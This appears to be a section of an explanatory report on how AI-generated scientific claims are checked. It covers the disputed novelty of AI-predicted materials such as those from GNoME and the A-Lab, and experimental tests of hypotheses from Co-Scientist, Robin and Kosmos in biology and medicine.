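Whether to rely on a result depends on what would happen if it were wrong. For more than a century, number theorists wrote papers that assumed the then-unproved Riemann hypothesis. This did little harm because the papers stated the assumption, so readers knew which results depended on it. A company that designs an encryption system around a theorem has more to lose, and should want a formal proof or a careful human check first. Anyone who relies on a theorem also needs to know exactly what it says. An engineer who had read only the headlines about Navier–Stokes might think OpenAI had shown that ordinary fluids can break down on their own, when the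 proof requires a specially chosen external force.

Understanding a proof matters most when deciding whom to reward. The institute cannot tell whether a solution depends crucially on earlier insights until someone has worked out which ideas the proof uses. For the Riemann proof, that means finding any published arguments among the 17 million lines, or in Sernau's shorter version, and judging how much Alpöge's initial strategy contributed. The need to assign credit justifies the institute's demand better than any doubt about correctness does, and it also justifies the slow timetable.

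The rules provide for solvers and for people who contributed earlier insights, but not for those who will have to explain a proof after a machine has found it. If the institute wants rigorous human understanding before it pays out, it could reserve part of the money for the mathematicians who supply that understanding.

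## What happened when AI-discovered materials were checked?

AI systems have proposed hundreds of thousands of new materials since 2023, but outside checks have so far confirmed very few of them. To check a new material, a chemist has to examine a powder that may not contain what its makers think it does, whereas a mathematician can check a formal proof by running a program on the same file.

"Discovering a material" can mean several things, each of which needs its own evidence: calculating that a compound should be stable, making it in a laboratory, identifying its structure, establishing that nobody had reported it before, or showing that it is useful.

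### Predicted stability

A compound is stable if separating into other substances would not lower its energy. Suppose two elements, A and B, form only one known compound, AB, with an energy of −0.40 electronvolts (eV) per atom relative to the pure elements. A chemist proposes another, A₃B. The same atoms could form a mixture with half of them in AB and half in pure A, at an average energy of −0.20 eV per atom. If A₃B has an energy of −0.15 eV per atom, it lies 0.05 eV (50 meV) per atom above that mixture and will tend to separate. At −0.25 eV per atom, it would be stable.

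The convex hull is the set of lines joining the most stable substances on a graph of energy against composition. A compound's energy above the convex hull is its height above those lines. For the unstable version of A₃B, it is 50 meV per atom. The hull includes only compounds that people have considered, so a compound can stop being "stable" when someone identifies a more stable competitor. Most calculations also apply only at absolute zero.

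*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google DeepMind's GNoME system searched for compounds below the hull. The system modified known crystals, for example by swapping some of their elements for similar ones, and used neural networks to estimate the energy of each candidate. It checked the promising ones with density functional theory (DFT), a slower calculation that uses a standard approximation to quantum mechanics. The results became training data for the next round. After six rounds, DFT calculations also found more than 80% of the structures that the networks predicted to be stable to be so, up from less than 6% at the start.

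GNoME found 2.2 million structures below the convex hull of earlier databases. Many were unstable relative to other new structures, so only 381,000 remained on the hull after all the new structures were added. DeepMind's announcement, *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023), described 380,000 of the structures as stable materials that could power future technologies.

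The 80% figure measures agreement with a calculation. The 736 structures that matched crystals other researchers had made independently are better evidence, because they show that the method can find real compounds. But 736 out of 381,000 is not a success rate, because nobody had tried to make most of the other structures.

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once credible, novel and useful. About 42,000 of the 384,870 entries in the published database, or 11%, contain radioactive elements that they considered impractical. One of these elements is actinium; a ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of it.

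They also picked ten entries at random and traced the structure of each to a known compound. Ten is a small sample, but if fewer than 74% of all the entries had familiar structures, the chance of drawing ten out of ten would be below 5%. A new combination of elements in a familiar structure can still be a real discovery. In some entries, though, the only novelty was an unlikely arrangement of atoms. One compound would be new only if zirconium, hafnium and niobium each occupied separate positions in the crystal, but zirconium and hafnium are so alike chemically that they almost always mix.

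The database as a whole showed the same pattern. Its four most common types of symmetry all lack a centre of symmetry and account for about a third of the entries. Among experimentally known crystals, only one of the 24 most common types lacks a centre, and it accounts for about 1% of those crystals. Cheetham and Seshadri concluded that GNoME had produced a list of proposed compounds and no new materials, although they thought the approach was sound and expected some of the compounds to be novel.

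### How the A-Lab worked

*Nature* published the GNoME paper on the same day as a paper about the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, funded mainly by the US Department of Energy. The A-Lab was supposed to show that machines could make predicted compounds almost as quickly as computers could propose them.

Its developers started with compounds that the Materials Project, a public database of calculations, marked as "theoretical" and placed on the hull or less than 10 meV per atom above it. They cross-checked these against DeepMind's data. They removed compounds with rare, toxic or radioactive elements, and compositions that appeared in a handbook or in data extracted from about 24,000 papers. Of the 432 candidates left, 146 were likely to survive in air, and the developers chose 58 whose ingredients were easy to obtain.

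For each target, a model trained on published recipes proposed up to five sets of ingredients by analogy with similar compounds, and another model proposed a temperature. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground up the product and measured it with X-rays for eight minutes. If the target made up less than half of the product, an algorithm used the result to plan another recipe.

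The A-Lab used X-ray measurements to identify what it had made. Crystals scatter X-rays at angles that depend on the spacing of their atoms, so each structure produces a characteristic pattern of peaks. Neural networks predicted which substances were in the sample. In a procedure called Rietveld refinement, a program then adjusted a model of those substances until its calculated pattern matched the measured one as closely as possible.

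In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported that in 17 days the A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 compounds it attempted. To their knowledge, 52 of the 58 had no previously reported synthesis.

### The reanalysis

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, criticised the results on X soon after publication. He and colleagues then went through the published X-ray patterns one by one. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, discuss 43 compounds, including two that people had helped to make by regrinding and reheating the samples. They found these faults in the 36 that the A-Lab's developers had classed as full successes:

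| Fault | Compounds affected |
|---|---|
| The model fits the measured pattern very badly | 18 |
| The model is not the structure that was predicted | 8 |
| Nothing shows the predicted arrangement of atoms, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The compound is already in the standard database of crystal structures | 3 |

Many compounds had more than one fault. Leeman and colleagues accepted that the A-Lab had made three of its 58 targets. But other researchers had already reported all three, so the A-Lab had discovered no new materials by the usual standard. The most convincing of the three was a mineral that geologists had described in 2023.

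The automated fitting went wrong partly because Rietveld refinement measures how well a chosen model fits the data, and a known material may fit just as well. Models with less symmetry also have more adjustable parameters, which makes a good fit easier to get by accident. And one small missing peak hardly changes the overall measure of fit, even if the proposed structure would have to produce that peak.

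The A-Lab's sample of Mg₃NiO₄ was almost certainly an ordinary mixed oxide. The Materials Project had predicted a crystal in which magnesium and nickel atoms alternate in a regular pattern, which would produce an extra X-ray diffraction peak at about 21 degrees. The sample had no such peak. Chemists have long known that magnesium oxide and nickel oxide mix in any proportion, and that the size of the crystal's repeating unit changes steadily with the mixture, from 4.214 ångströms for pure magnesium oxide to 4.172 for pure nickel oxide. A mixture with one nickel atom for every three of magnesium should therefore measure about 4.203 ångströms, which is what the A-Lab found.

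For another compound, the A-Lab's scans started at 10 degrees, so they missed the peak at 9.3 degrees that would have distinguished the predicted structure from a known one. Five more of the lab's products were probably relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used.

The reanalysis also had weaknesses. Leeman and colleagues reconstructed the data from published graphs, and they did not claim that their alternative fits were definitive. They showed that the evidence did not establish the original claims, not that every synthesis failed. But the developers claimed to have made new materials, so it was up to them to rule out known ones.

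### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project with Yan Zeng, responded in December 2023 with more data that he said confirmed the syntheses. Chemistry World quotes him as having "no doubt" that a human could do a better refinement, but he said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. This is a fair defence of the A-Lab as an engineering project, but it does not justify the word "novel" in the paper's title, because readers wanted to know whether the materials were new, not who had done the refinement.

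*Nature* published an *Author Correction* in 2026, more than two years after the paper. In it, Szymanski and colleagues explain that they had meant the materials were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that had mistakenly been included in the training data, which left 40 reported successes out of 57 targets. They then refitted the patterns by hand, and other scientists reviewed the new fits. The team confirmed 36 of the 40 and classed the other four as inconclusive.

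The revised paper has a new title, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. It now states that a synthesis counts as successful even if it produced a partly disordered version of the target, and that the same or closely related compositions had been reported earlier for many of the targets. The copy in PubMed Central still has a one-line summary saying that the A-Lab "discovered and synthesized 41 novel compounds".

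The 36 confirmed successes and Leeman and colleagues' count of zero differ mostly because the corrected figure includes disordered and previously reported compounds, while the critics' figure excludes both. The two groups also disagree about the evidence. The developers say that no satisfactory fit is possible in any of the 36 cases without the target, while Leeman and colleagues thought that known substances could explain nearly all the patterns. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review of robotic research, treats the record as good evidence that a machine can run a campaign of syntheses, and uses the corrected figures for what the machine made.

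The A-Lab's developers deserve some credit for the outcome because they listed their failures and published the X-ray pattern behind every claimed success. Without those patterns, nobody could have found the mistakes. *Nature*'s referees had access to the same kind of evidence before publication, but checking 41 refinements properly is far more work than most referees can do.

### Why the calculations missed disorder

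Two-thirds of the A-Lab's full successes were probably disordered compounds that calculations had represented as ordered. Density functional theory (DFT) works with whole atoms in definite places, so databases usually describe a crystal by a small unit that repeats exactly. But in a real crystal, two similar elements may be scattered at random over the same set of positions.

Entropy explains why disorder so often wins. If a crystal has N sites, half of them occupied by one element and half by another, there are about 2^N ways to arrange the atoms. Entropy is Boltzmann's constant, k, multiplied by the natural logarithm of the number of arrangements, which gives k ln 2 per site. The crystal's free energy, which determines the stable form at a given temperature, falls by the temperature times the entropy. Since k is 8.62 × 10⁻⁵ eV per kelvin, the reduction at 1,000 K is

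1,000 × 8.62 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.693 ≈ 0.06 eV per site.

Suppose DFT finds that an ordered arrangement is 0.04 eV per site lower in energy than a random one. The calculation is correct at absolute zero, and a database will list the ordered compound. But in a furnace at 1,000 K, the random arrangement has the lower free energy by about 0.02 eV per site. The ordered arrangement is stable only below about 670 K, where atoms in many solids move so slowly that the sample stays disordered as it cools.

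The effect per atom depends on what fraction of the crystal's sites the elements share. If they share a quarter of the sites, 0.06 eV per site comes to 15 meV per atom. GNoME's networks predicted DFT energies to within about 11 meV per atom, so the neglected entropy can be larger than the error the developers were working to reduce. This estimate assumes perfectly random mixing, but real crystals often keep some local order, which makes the effect smaller.

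Researchers have been able to model disorder for decades, but the methods take too much computing to apply to hundreds of thousands of candidates. Leeman and colleagues argue that the difference matters because disorder can change how a material conducts electricity, responds to a magnet or speeds up a reaction. A disordered compound that nobody has reported can still be a discovery, but it is not the compound that the calculation predicted.

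### New to whom?

Microsoft's MatterGen, which the company's researchers described in *Nature* in 2025, led to a similar dispute about a single compound. The generative model starts with a random arrangement of atoms and gradually turns it into a crystal, and users can ask for a particular property. Its developers asked for materials that resist compression, with a target of 200 gigapascals. A partner laboratory made one of the suggested materials, TaCr₂O₆, and measured 169 gigapascals.

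MatterGen had proposed an ordered structure, but tantalum and chromium shared sites in the sample. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that chemists had already made a disordered form of the compound in 1971. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt argued that it was in the model's training data.

The ordered structure MatterGen generated may well be new, but the laboratory did not make it, and the compound it did make was probably not new. The compound's measured property was still within about 16% of the target, which is some evidence that MatterGen can generate materials with a chosen property, but one compound is too few to show how reliably it does so.

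Novelty is hard to check even for people who know about these cases. Di Gianluca and colleagues screened their targets against databases and later found earlier reports of three compounds they had made. One of them, YSnCu, was in the standard database of known crystals, but the Materials Project labelled it "theoretical", the label the A-Lab's developers had used to select their targets. A missing database entry is therefore poor evidence that a compound is new, and a reason to search the literature more thoroughly.

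### How often the predictions come true

Di Gianluca and colleagues at the University of Florida tested the reliability of three large materials databases. They chose 34 compounds that at least one of the databases listed as stable or nearly stable, and tried to make each by melting its elements together in an electric arc. They counted a prediction as successful only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before.

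Three of the 34 targets passed. Another five formed an ordered compound at the right composition, but three of these were already known, one had a different structure than predicted, and one was a close relative of a known compound. Ten targets produced a disordered version of the prediction, although X-rays could not rule out the ordered version for three of them. Iron and cobalt, for example, differ by only one electron and scatter X-rays almost identically. Most of the other 16 separated into several substances or gave patterns that the researchers could not fully explain.

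The success rate was about 9% (3 of 34), but some of the failed targets might be made by another method. Arc melting is quick and cheap, but samples cool so fast that they can keep the disorder they had at high temperature. The databases are also inconsistent, as 14 of the 31 targets that appear in more than one database are below the hull in one and above it in another.

Earlier tests had very mixed results. Di Gianluca and colleagues compare their own with work by teams under Gautier, Narayan and Prein, and with the A-Lab:

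| Test | Targets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gautier and colleagues | 16 | 15 formed in the predicted structure, all previously unreported |
| Narayan and colleagues | 15 | None formed |
| Prein and colleagues | 16 | 7 formed, 6 of them already reported |
| A-Lab, after correction | 57 | 36 formed, including disordered and known compounds |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 34 | 3 new compounds in a predicted structure |

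Gautier's team did much better than the others by working within one well-understood chemical family. Their six purest products were at least 130 meV per atom below the hull, about five times the typical margin of the compounds that formed in Florida. With a margin that large, a modest error in the calculation or a gain in entropy is unlikely to matter. This result fits the argument Smit and Garcia (2026) make in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery*, that AI can turn predictions into real materials only when combined with deep chemical insight.

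Quick computational filters might help where chemists know less. The Florida group used an existing neural network that estimates from a compound's formula how likely it is to be disordered. None of the 14 targets with an estimate above 50% formed as predicted. The researchers then looked for targets that had an estimate below 20%, lay below the hull in one of the databases, and had a structure in which small atomic vibrations would not grow and break up the crystal. Eight of the 11 targets that met all three conditions formed an ordered compound, and none of the other 23 targets did.

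That separation is impressive, but the group chose the combination after seeing which compounds had formed. The filter will probably do worse on new data, as happens when an AI system picks its best method by looking at the test scores. Three of the eight compounds were also known already. The filter is easy enough to try on any list of candidates, so another laboratory could test it by fixing the conditions in advance.

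### From compound to useful material

Even a new and correctly identified compound may have no use. Merchant and colleagues listed 528 GNoME compounds that might conduct lithium ions well enough for solid batteries. Cheetham and Seshadri objected that the paper's examples contain elements that help lithium move but usually break down at a battery's voltage. Settling such a question requires measurements on real samples.

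A 2024 preprint by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at MIT, reported that scientists at a large company who used an AI tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patent applications. The paper seemed to show that AI was already producing useful materials, and prominent economists praised it. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings and asked arXiv to withdraw the paper. The claim came from a researcher rather than an AI system, and its early acceptance was an ordinary failure to check where his data had come from.

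Some newer robotic laboratories avoid having to prove that a material is new by improving materials that chemists already know how to make. Rainbow, a system with four robotic modules, carried out 3,648 syntheses of perovskite nanocrystals, which are tiny light-emitting crystals. It searched for recipes that gave bright, pure light at six chosen energies, and its developers then scaled up production thirtyfold, according to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*. An instrument can measure each sample's brightness and colour directly, so a mistake about the crystal's structure would matter much less than it did for the A-Lab.

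This approach is harder to apply to the solids that GNoME and the A-Lab worked on. *Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026) notes that automating experiments at scale is still difficult for materials that need high temperatures or several processing steps.

### Standards for claiming a new material

Leeman and colleagues end their reanalysis with recommendations for anyone who predicts materials or runs an automated laboratory:

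1. State in what respect the material is new.
2. Consider disorder explicitly when predicting a compound.
3. Do not judge a fit by its statistics alone.
4. Measure the composition of the sample as well as its structure.
5. Test whether a known material could explain the data.

The last of these would have prevented most of the A-Lab's false claims. It means fitting the pattern with every known substance that the ingredients could plausibly form, including disordered ones, and claiming a new compound only if it fits clearly better. If the claim depends on how atoms are ordered, the evidence has to show that ordering. X-rays sometimes cannot show it, and researchers may then need neutron diffraction, which can distinguish some elements that scatter X-rays almost equally. If researchers can grow a single crystal, it also gives much more reliable information about structure than a powder.

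The A-Lab reported about two successes a day, but Leeman and colleagues warn that a robotic laboratory may be no faster than a traditional one if people have to interpret every sample. AI can do some of this analysis. The Florida group had Claude search the literature and run refinements following their instructions, then checked its output against the measurements and chose the final structures themselves. They compared ordered and disordered models for every sample and published their failures as well as their successes.

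Published failures are especially useful here because the databases contain few of them. A model trained only on compounds people have made gets little information about which compounds cannot be made. Di Gianluca and colleagues point out that their disorder filter has the same limitation, so the most demanding test would be on combinations of elements that nobody has tried.

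## How are AI-generated hypotheses in biology and medicine tested?

Correctly identifying a new crystal shows that it exists, but showing that a drug works on cells in a dish is far from showing that it helps patients. Most promising drugs fail between those two stages. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* therefore recommends asking which level of claim a test supports, not just whether a test was done.

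Three systems illustrate the range of tests. Google's Co-Scientist proposes hypotheses for people to investigate. Robin, from the San Francisco organisation FutureHouse, proposes experiments and analyses the results. Kosmos, from the company Edison Scientific, looks for discoveries in existing data.

### An answer that nobody had published

José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, studies cf-PICIs, stretches of DNA that carry antibiotic resistance genes between bacteria. They travel in particles built like phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Each particle has a head that holds the DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium. A given tail fits only certain bacteria, so the spread of cf-PICIs through many species was puzzling. Penadés's team spent most of a decade working out that cf-PICIs can use tails from different phages to reach different hosts.

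In 2024, before the team published its explanation, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist. Within two days it returned five possible explanations and ranked the team's own first. According to Google DeepMind, Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether someone had got into his computer, and the company confirmed that nobody had.

Critics object that the group's earlier papers already contained much of the answer. *Pirating conserved phage mechanisms promotes promiscuous staphylococcal pathogenicity island transfer* (2017) described related islands of DNA that move between species by exploiting machinery many phages share. It reported nearly identical islands in two species of *Staphylococcus*, with 3 differences in 13,847 letters of DNA. *Hijacking the Hijackers* (Fillol-Salom, Bacarizo and colleagues, 2019) described islands in *E. coli* that redirect a phage's packaging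 system to their own DNA. In 2023 the group reported that cf-PICIs make their own heads and take only their tails from phages. Co-Scientist can search the literature, so the main step left was to suggest that the tails come from phages with different hosts.

That was still the right step, and Co-Scientist ranked it above four others. But the objection weakens the comparison between two days and a decade, because Penadés's question already included the fact that cf-PICIs exist and occur in many species, which people had to discover first. A good hypothesis at the start might have saved the team years, as Google DeepMind says, but someone would still have had to confirm it by experiment.

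### Five targets for liver fibrosis

Gary Peltz's team at Stanford University asked Co-Scientist which epigenetic changes might contribute to liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue that can lead to cirrhosis. Epigenetic changes affect the activity of genes without altering their sequence. Answering the question required new experiments. Co-Scientist suggested three proteins to target with drugs, and Peltz picked two others from his reading of the literature.

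*AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of the drugs on organoids, tiny liver-like structures grown from human stem cells. The researchers added each drug together with TGFβ, a protein that causes scarring. Cells that produced collagen, the main material of scars, glowed under a microscope. A second stain let the researchers count the cells and so detect drugs that were merely poisonous. For comparison, they used untreated organoids, organoids with TGFβ alone, and organoids with drugs already known to reduce fibrosis.

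| Target | Chosen by | Result in organoids |
|---|---|---|
| HDAC | Co-Scientist | Vorinostat blocked fibrosis without toxicity |
| BRD4 | Co-Scientist | All three drugs blocked fibrosis without toxicity |
| DNMT1 | Co-Scientist | No reduction in fibrosis, and the drug was toxic |
| EZH2 | Peltz | No reduction in fibrosis |
| SMARCA2/4 | Peltz | No reduction in fibrosis |

Two of Co-Scientist's three targets worked and neither of Peltz's two did, but this is very weak evidence that Co-Scientist is better at picking targets. If two of the five targets were going to work and chance decided who picked which, both would be among Co-Scientist's three 30% of the time. Two successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate from about 10% to 99%, and none out of two with any rate up to about 84%. Counted by drug instead of target, Co-Scientist had four successes out of five, but three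 of those drugs act on the same protein, so they are not independent tests.

It is also unclear whether the comparison was fair. Guan and colleagues say that Peltz selected "two other epigenomic targets", so he may have had to avoid the ones Co-Scientist had already named, and he was only one expert. It would be better to collect picks separately from a dozen specialists and the system, then test all of them without telling the laboratory where each came from.

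The results about the drugs are more informative. Vorinostat, an approved cancer treatment, prevented 91% of the changes that TGFβ caused in how the cells' DNA was packed. But the researchers added the drugs at the same time as TGFβ, so they showed only that the drugs can prevent scarring. Patients usually have scars before they see a doctor. The organoids also lacked immune cells, which play an important part in liver disease.

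Vorinostat had already reduced liver fibrosis in rodents, so its effect was not a complete surprise either. Drugs against EZH2, one of Peltz's targets, had also reduced fibrosis in two mouse models. The organoid results therefore matched the animal evidence for only one of the two targets, and it would take a trial in patients to find out which kind of evidence better predicts the effect in people. Twelve of the paper's 21 authors work for Google's parent company, but the researchers who generated the experimental data do not.

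### Robin and macular degeneration

Robin went further than Co-Scientist by analysing the laboratory data and using the results to choose the next drugs to test (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025, *Robin*). Its developers applied it to dry macular degeneration, the leading cause of irreversible sight loss in developed countries.

Given the name of the disease, macular degeneration, Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms that might cause it, with a laboratory test for each. A language model compared the proposals in pairs, and the one it rated highest concerned phagocytosis, in which cells swallow and digest debris. The retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells at the back of the eye, uses phagocytosis to clear away worn-out pieces of the light-sensitive cells, but this works badly in patients with macular degeneration. Robin then reviewed about 400 papers and ranked 30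 existing drugs that might improve it.

The researchers tested the top five candidates on a line of human retinal cells. Robin had suggested feeding the cells real fragments of light-sensitive cells, but the researchers used beads that glow once a cell has swallowed them, because these were easier to obtain. They gave the cells a drug for an hour, then added the beads for three hours. Control cells received only the solvent. The drug Y-27632 increased phagocytosis (the swallowing of material by cells), so in the next round Robin suggested more drugs, including ripasudil, which works the same way and which doctors in Japan prescribe for glaucoma.

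Ripasudil increased phagocytosis the most, but the size of the increase is uncertain. Robin's analysis in the preprint and a person's analysis of the same data both found an increase, but Robin put phagocytosis at 7.5 times the control level and the person put it at 1.75 times. The person also subtracted some background light, but there was too little of it to explain the difference. A later article, *put the lab in the loop*, gives Robin's figure as 1.89, which suggests that the team revised it.

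The experiment also can't show that ripasudil is better than Y-27632, because the researchers tested each drug at only one concentration, and ripasudil's was five times as high. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that a definitive comparison would need other doses and longer exposure.

People dispute how original the idea was. In *A Human Retinal Pigment Epithelium-Based Screening Platform*, Schreiter, Vafia and colleagues (2020) had already screened for compounds that increase phagocytosis. Robin's literature search had also found a paper in which Y-27632 improved phagocytosis in cells from human donors. Ghareeb and colleagues say, however, that nobody had proposed drugs of this type for dry macular degeneration on these grounds. The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* reports that some people on Twitter called the idea obvious in retrospect. The team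 replied that it would have been very hard to find without AI, but did not present it as a bold leap.

Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, call the project's intellectual framework "entirely AI-driven". This is a slight exaggeration, since people changed the material in the test and the data analysis relied heavily on experts' prompts. In a May 2026 update, they report testing the approach on retinal cells taken more directly from human tissue, which model the eye better than a long-established cell line. Robin has also proposed KL001, an experimental drug that acts on the cells' daily rhythm and has never been given to a person.

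The work did not test ripasudil in patients with macular degeneration. The cells took up beads for three hours, which is very different from clearing debris for decades, and it is not known whether more phagocytosis would slow the loss of sight. Ripasudil is given as glaucoma drops, which act near the front of the eye, so researchers would also have to find out how much of the drug reaches the back.

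### Auditing Kosmos

Kosmos starts with a research goal and a dataset. It runs for up to 12 hours, alternating between analysing the data and searching the literature, and then writes reports in which every statement cites a paper or a piece of code. An average run involves 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers.

Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, extracted 102 statements from three reports and asked expert scientists to check them. The experts did their own analysis or literature search without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited, and classified each statement as supported or refuted. The published percentages imply these counts:

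| Type of statement | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature review | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

The 57.9% figure matters most for judging hypotheses. Whether some genes are less active in old neurons is a question about data, but readers usually want to know whether that decline causes the neurons to die, which is a matter of interpretation. Mitchener and colleagues suggest that Kosmos does worse at interpretation because it tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. Evaluators also noticed that it made excessively strong claims.

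With only 19 interpretations, the true rate could be anywhere from about a third to 80%. The developers also chose the three reports, which they describe as representative. Even at the overall rate of 79.4%, about five of the roughly 25 claims behind each discovery would be wrong on average. The report wouldn't show which ones, so the reader would have a lot to check.

A study of heart scarring shows the same contrast. Kosmos and human analysts both used genetic data to look for proteins whose levels might affect scarring. Each found 32, and 31 were the same. Kosmos then suggested that a genetic variant affects one of these proteins by disrupting a site where a regulatory molecule binds, but standard databases list no such site there.

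Kosmos's most original finding concerned the entorhinal cortex, a part of the brain that Alzheimer's disease affects early. In data from mice, it found that a family of genes called flippases becomes less active with age in the vulnerable neurons there. These genes help keep a particular molecule on the inside of the cell's membrane. When the molecule appears on the outside, it signals immune cells to eat the cell. Kosmos proposed that this is why the neurons are vulnerable.

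The developers found the same decline, though smaller, in another group's mouse data, and a similar trend in brain tissue from people with Alzheimer's disease. These checks make it likely that the decline is real, but they do not show that it kills neurons. To test that, researchers would have to restore the flippases in ageing neurons and see whether more of the neurons survived.

### Was the answer in the training data?

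A test of an AI-generated hypothesis is misleading if the system has already seen the answer. This leakage can happen when the underlying language model learns the answer during training or when the system finds it online while working on the problem.

Unpublished results offer the best protection, and Penadés used one in his test. Kosmos also received unpublished data, in its case measurements from the brains of mice whose body temperature researchers had lowered. It identified the same main chemical change as the original team, and nine of its top 15 substances matched theirs. Unpublished work can still leak through talks or conference abstracts, so researchers need to check what they have made public in any form.

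Another test was riskier because it used a published result that might have been in the training data. Kosmos reproduced findings from a February 2025 preprint about the connections between neurons. Mitchener and colleagues repeated the run with models trained before the preprint appeared and got the same main findings. An older model could still have found the preprint by searching, so the researchers also checked the search records of the original run and found that Kosmos had not opened it.

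Leakage is less of a concern when the test is a new experiment. Nobody knew whether ripasudil would make retinal cells take in more beads, so Robin could not have looked it up. Earlier papers can still make a success less surprising, as they did for vorinostat, but that affects how much credit the system deserves, not whether the drug works.

### Who chose what to test?

People decided which hypotheses to test in the laboratory in all these experiments, so a success rate usually reflects their judgement as well as the system's. For example, Gottweis and colleagues gave oncologists 30 of Co-Scientist's top-ranked suggestions of existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. The oncologists chose five, and three of these inhibited leukaemia cells. The team then asked Co-Scientist for drugs with no previous laboratory evidence against the disease. Experts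 chose three of these, and one worked.

A result of three out of five is hard to interpret without knowing how well the oncologists would have done alone. Cancer cells in a dish are sensitive to many drugs, so some randomly chosen ones might also have passed. A laboratory could find out by testing the system's top choices, the oncologists' own choices, and a random sample from the same list of approved drugs.

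Robin's developers gave more of the selection to a language model. They wrote its instructions using experts' comparisons of drug candidates, and on average 7.25 of the model's top ten were also in the experts' top ten. Chance would give about 3.3 if there were 30 candidates. When shown the same pair twice, the model made the same choice 88% of the time, compared with 61% for the experts. These results show that the model can imitate expert preferences consistently, but they don't test whether those preferences predict which drugs work, and Peltz's two picks suggest they may not.

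Developers also choose which projects to publish, so the number of attempts matters as much here as in mathematics. For three of the seven discoveries that Mitchener and colleagues present, preliminary runs of Kosmos gave different results depending on how people had prepared the data.

### From a dish to a patient

A drug that works on cells normally has to pass several further tests before doctors can prescribe it. The times and costs below are only rough, and they vary a great deal between diseases:

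| Step | What it can show | Typical time | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells or organoids | The drug changes a process in human cells | Weeks to months | Thousands to tens of thousands of dollars |
| Animal studies | It has an effect in a living body without obvious harm | Months to two years | Hundreds of thousands to millions |
| Phase 1 trial | People can tolerate it, and at what dose | One to two years | Millions |
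| Phase 2 trial | It shows signs of helping patients | Two to four years | Around ten to twenty million |
| Phase 3 trial | It helps more than a placebo or the usual treatment | Three to four years | Tens to hundreds of millions |

Only about one in ten drugs that enter phase 1 is eventually approved. Vorinostat and ripasudil could skip some of the early safety work because people already take them. But they would still need new safety data, since a risk that is acceptable for a few months of cancer treatment may be too high for someone who takes the drug for years.

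The leukaemia results show that a drug can work on cells in the lab and still do poorly in patients. Binimetinib, one of the three drugs that worked, stopped the growth of most of the leukaemia cell lines at very low concentrations. But it had already done poorly in a phase 2 trial in patients whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment. Co-Scientist suggested giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead. It might work better in them, but the cell experiments can't show whether it would.

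KIRA6, the one success among the drugs with no earlier evidence, was much less effective against some leukaemia cell lines than others. It halved the growth of one line at 10 nanomolar, while halving the growth of non-cancerous control cells took 180. Gottweis and colleagues point to this 18-fold difference as a possible margin of safety. But two of the other three leukaemia lines required 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, and doses that high would harm the control cells more than the leukaemia cells.

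Repeating these experiments in another laboratory would be a cheaper next step than a trial. Robin's developers themselves carried out the second test on retinal cells, so it was not an independent replication. Google DeepMind now funds some independent scientists to test hypotheses from its agents.

*Nature* published the papers on Co-Scientist and Robin in May 2026, but the treatments these systems proposed still need preclinical tests and clinical trials, according to Nature Asia's *AI research assistants that may accelerate scientific discovery* (2026).

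A few other AI-originated hypotheses have got further in testing. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) mentions TNIK, a protein that an AI system identified as a target for treating lung fibrosis. A drug against TNIK has reached phase 2 trials. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients in China, published in 2025, patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out an average of 20 millilitres less. Each group had fewer than 20 patients, and the trial was mainly designed to test safety, so the difference could be due to chance. A larger and longer trial is needed to show whether the drug slows the disease.

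## What are research funders doing?

A larger trial of the TNIK drug needs funding, as do most of the other tests that AI-generated hypotheses still require. Outside industry, the money usually comes from a public agency or a charity. Funders also decide whether scientists may use AI to write grant applications and whether referees may use it to assess them.

### Rules for applicants and referees

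The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research, tightened its rules after a few scientists began submitting large numbers of applications. UC Davis quotes the agency as saying that AI tools had enabled some of them to submit more than 40 in a single round. Since 25 September 2025, NIH (2025) has accepted no more than six applications a year from each principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project. It also refuses applications if AI has "substantially developed" them or any section of them, because it does not regard them as the applicant's original ideas. If NIH detects AI use after awarding a grant, it can suspend or end the grant, withhold future awards and refer the case to the office that investigates research misconduct.

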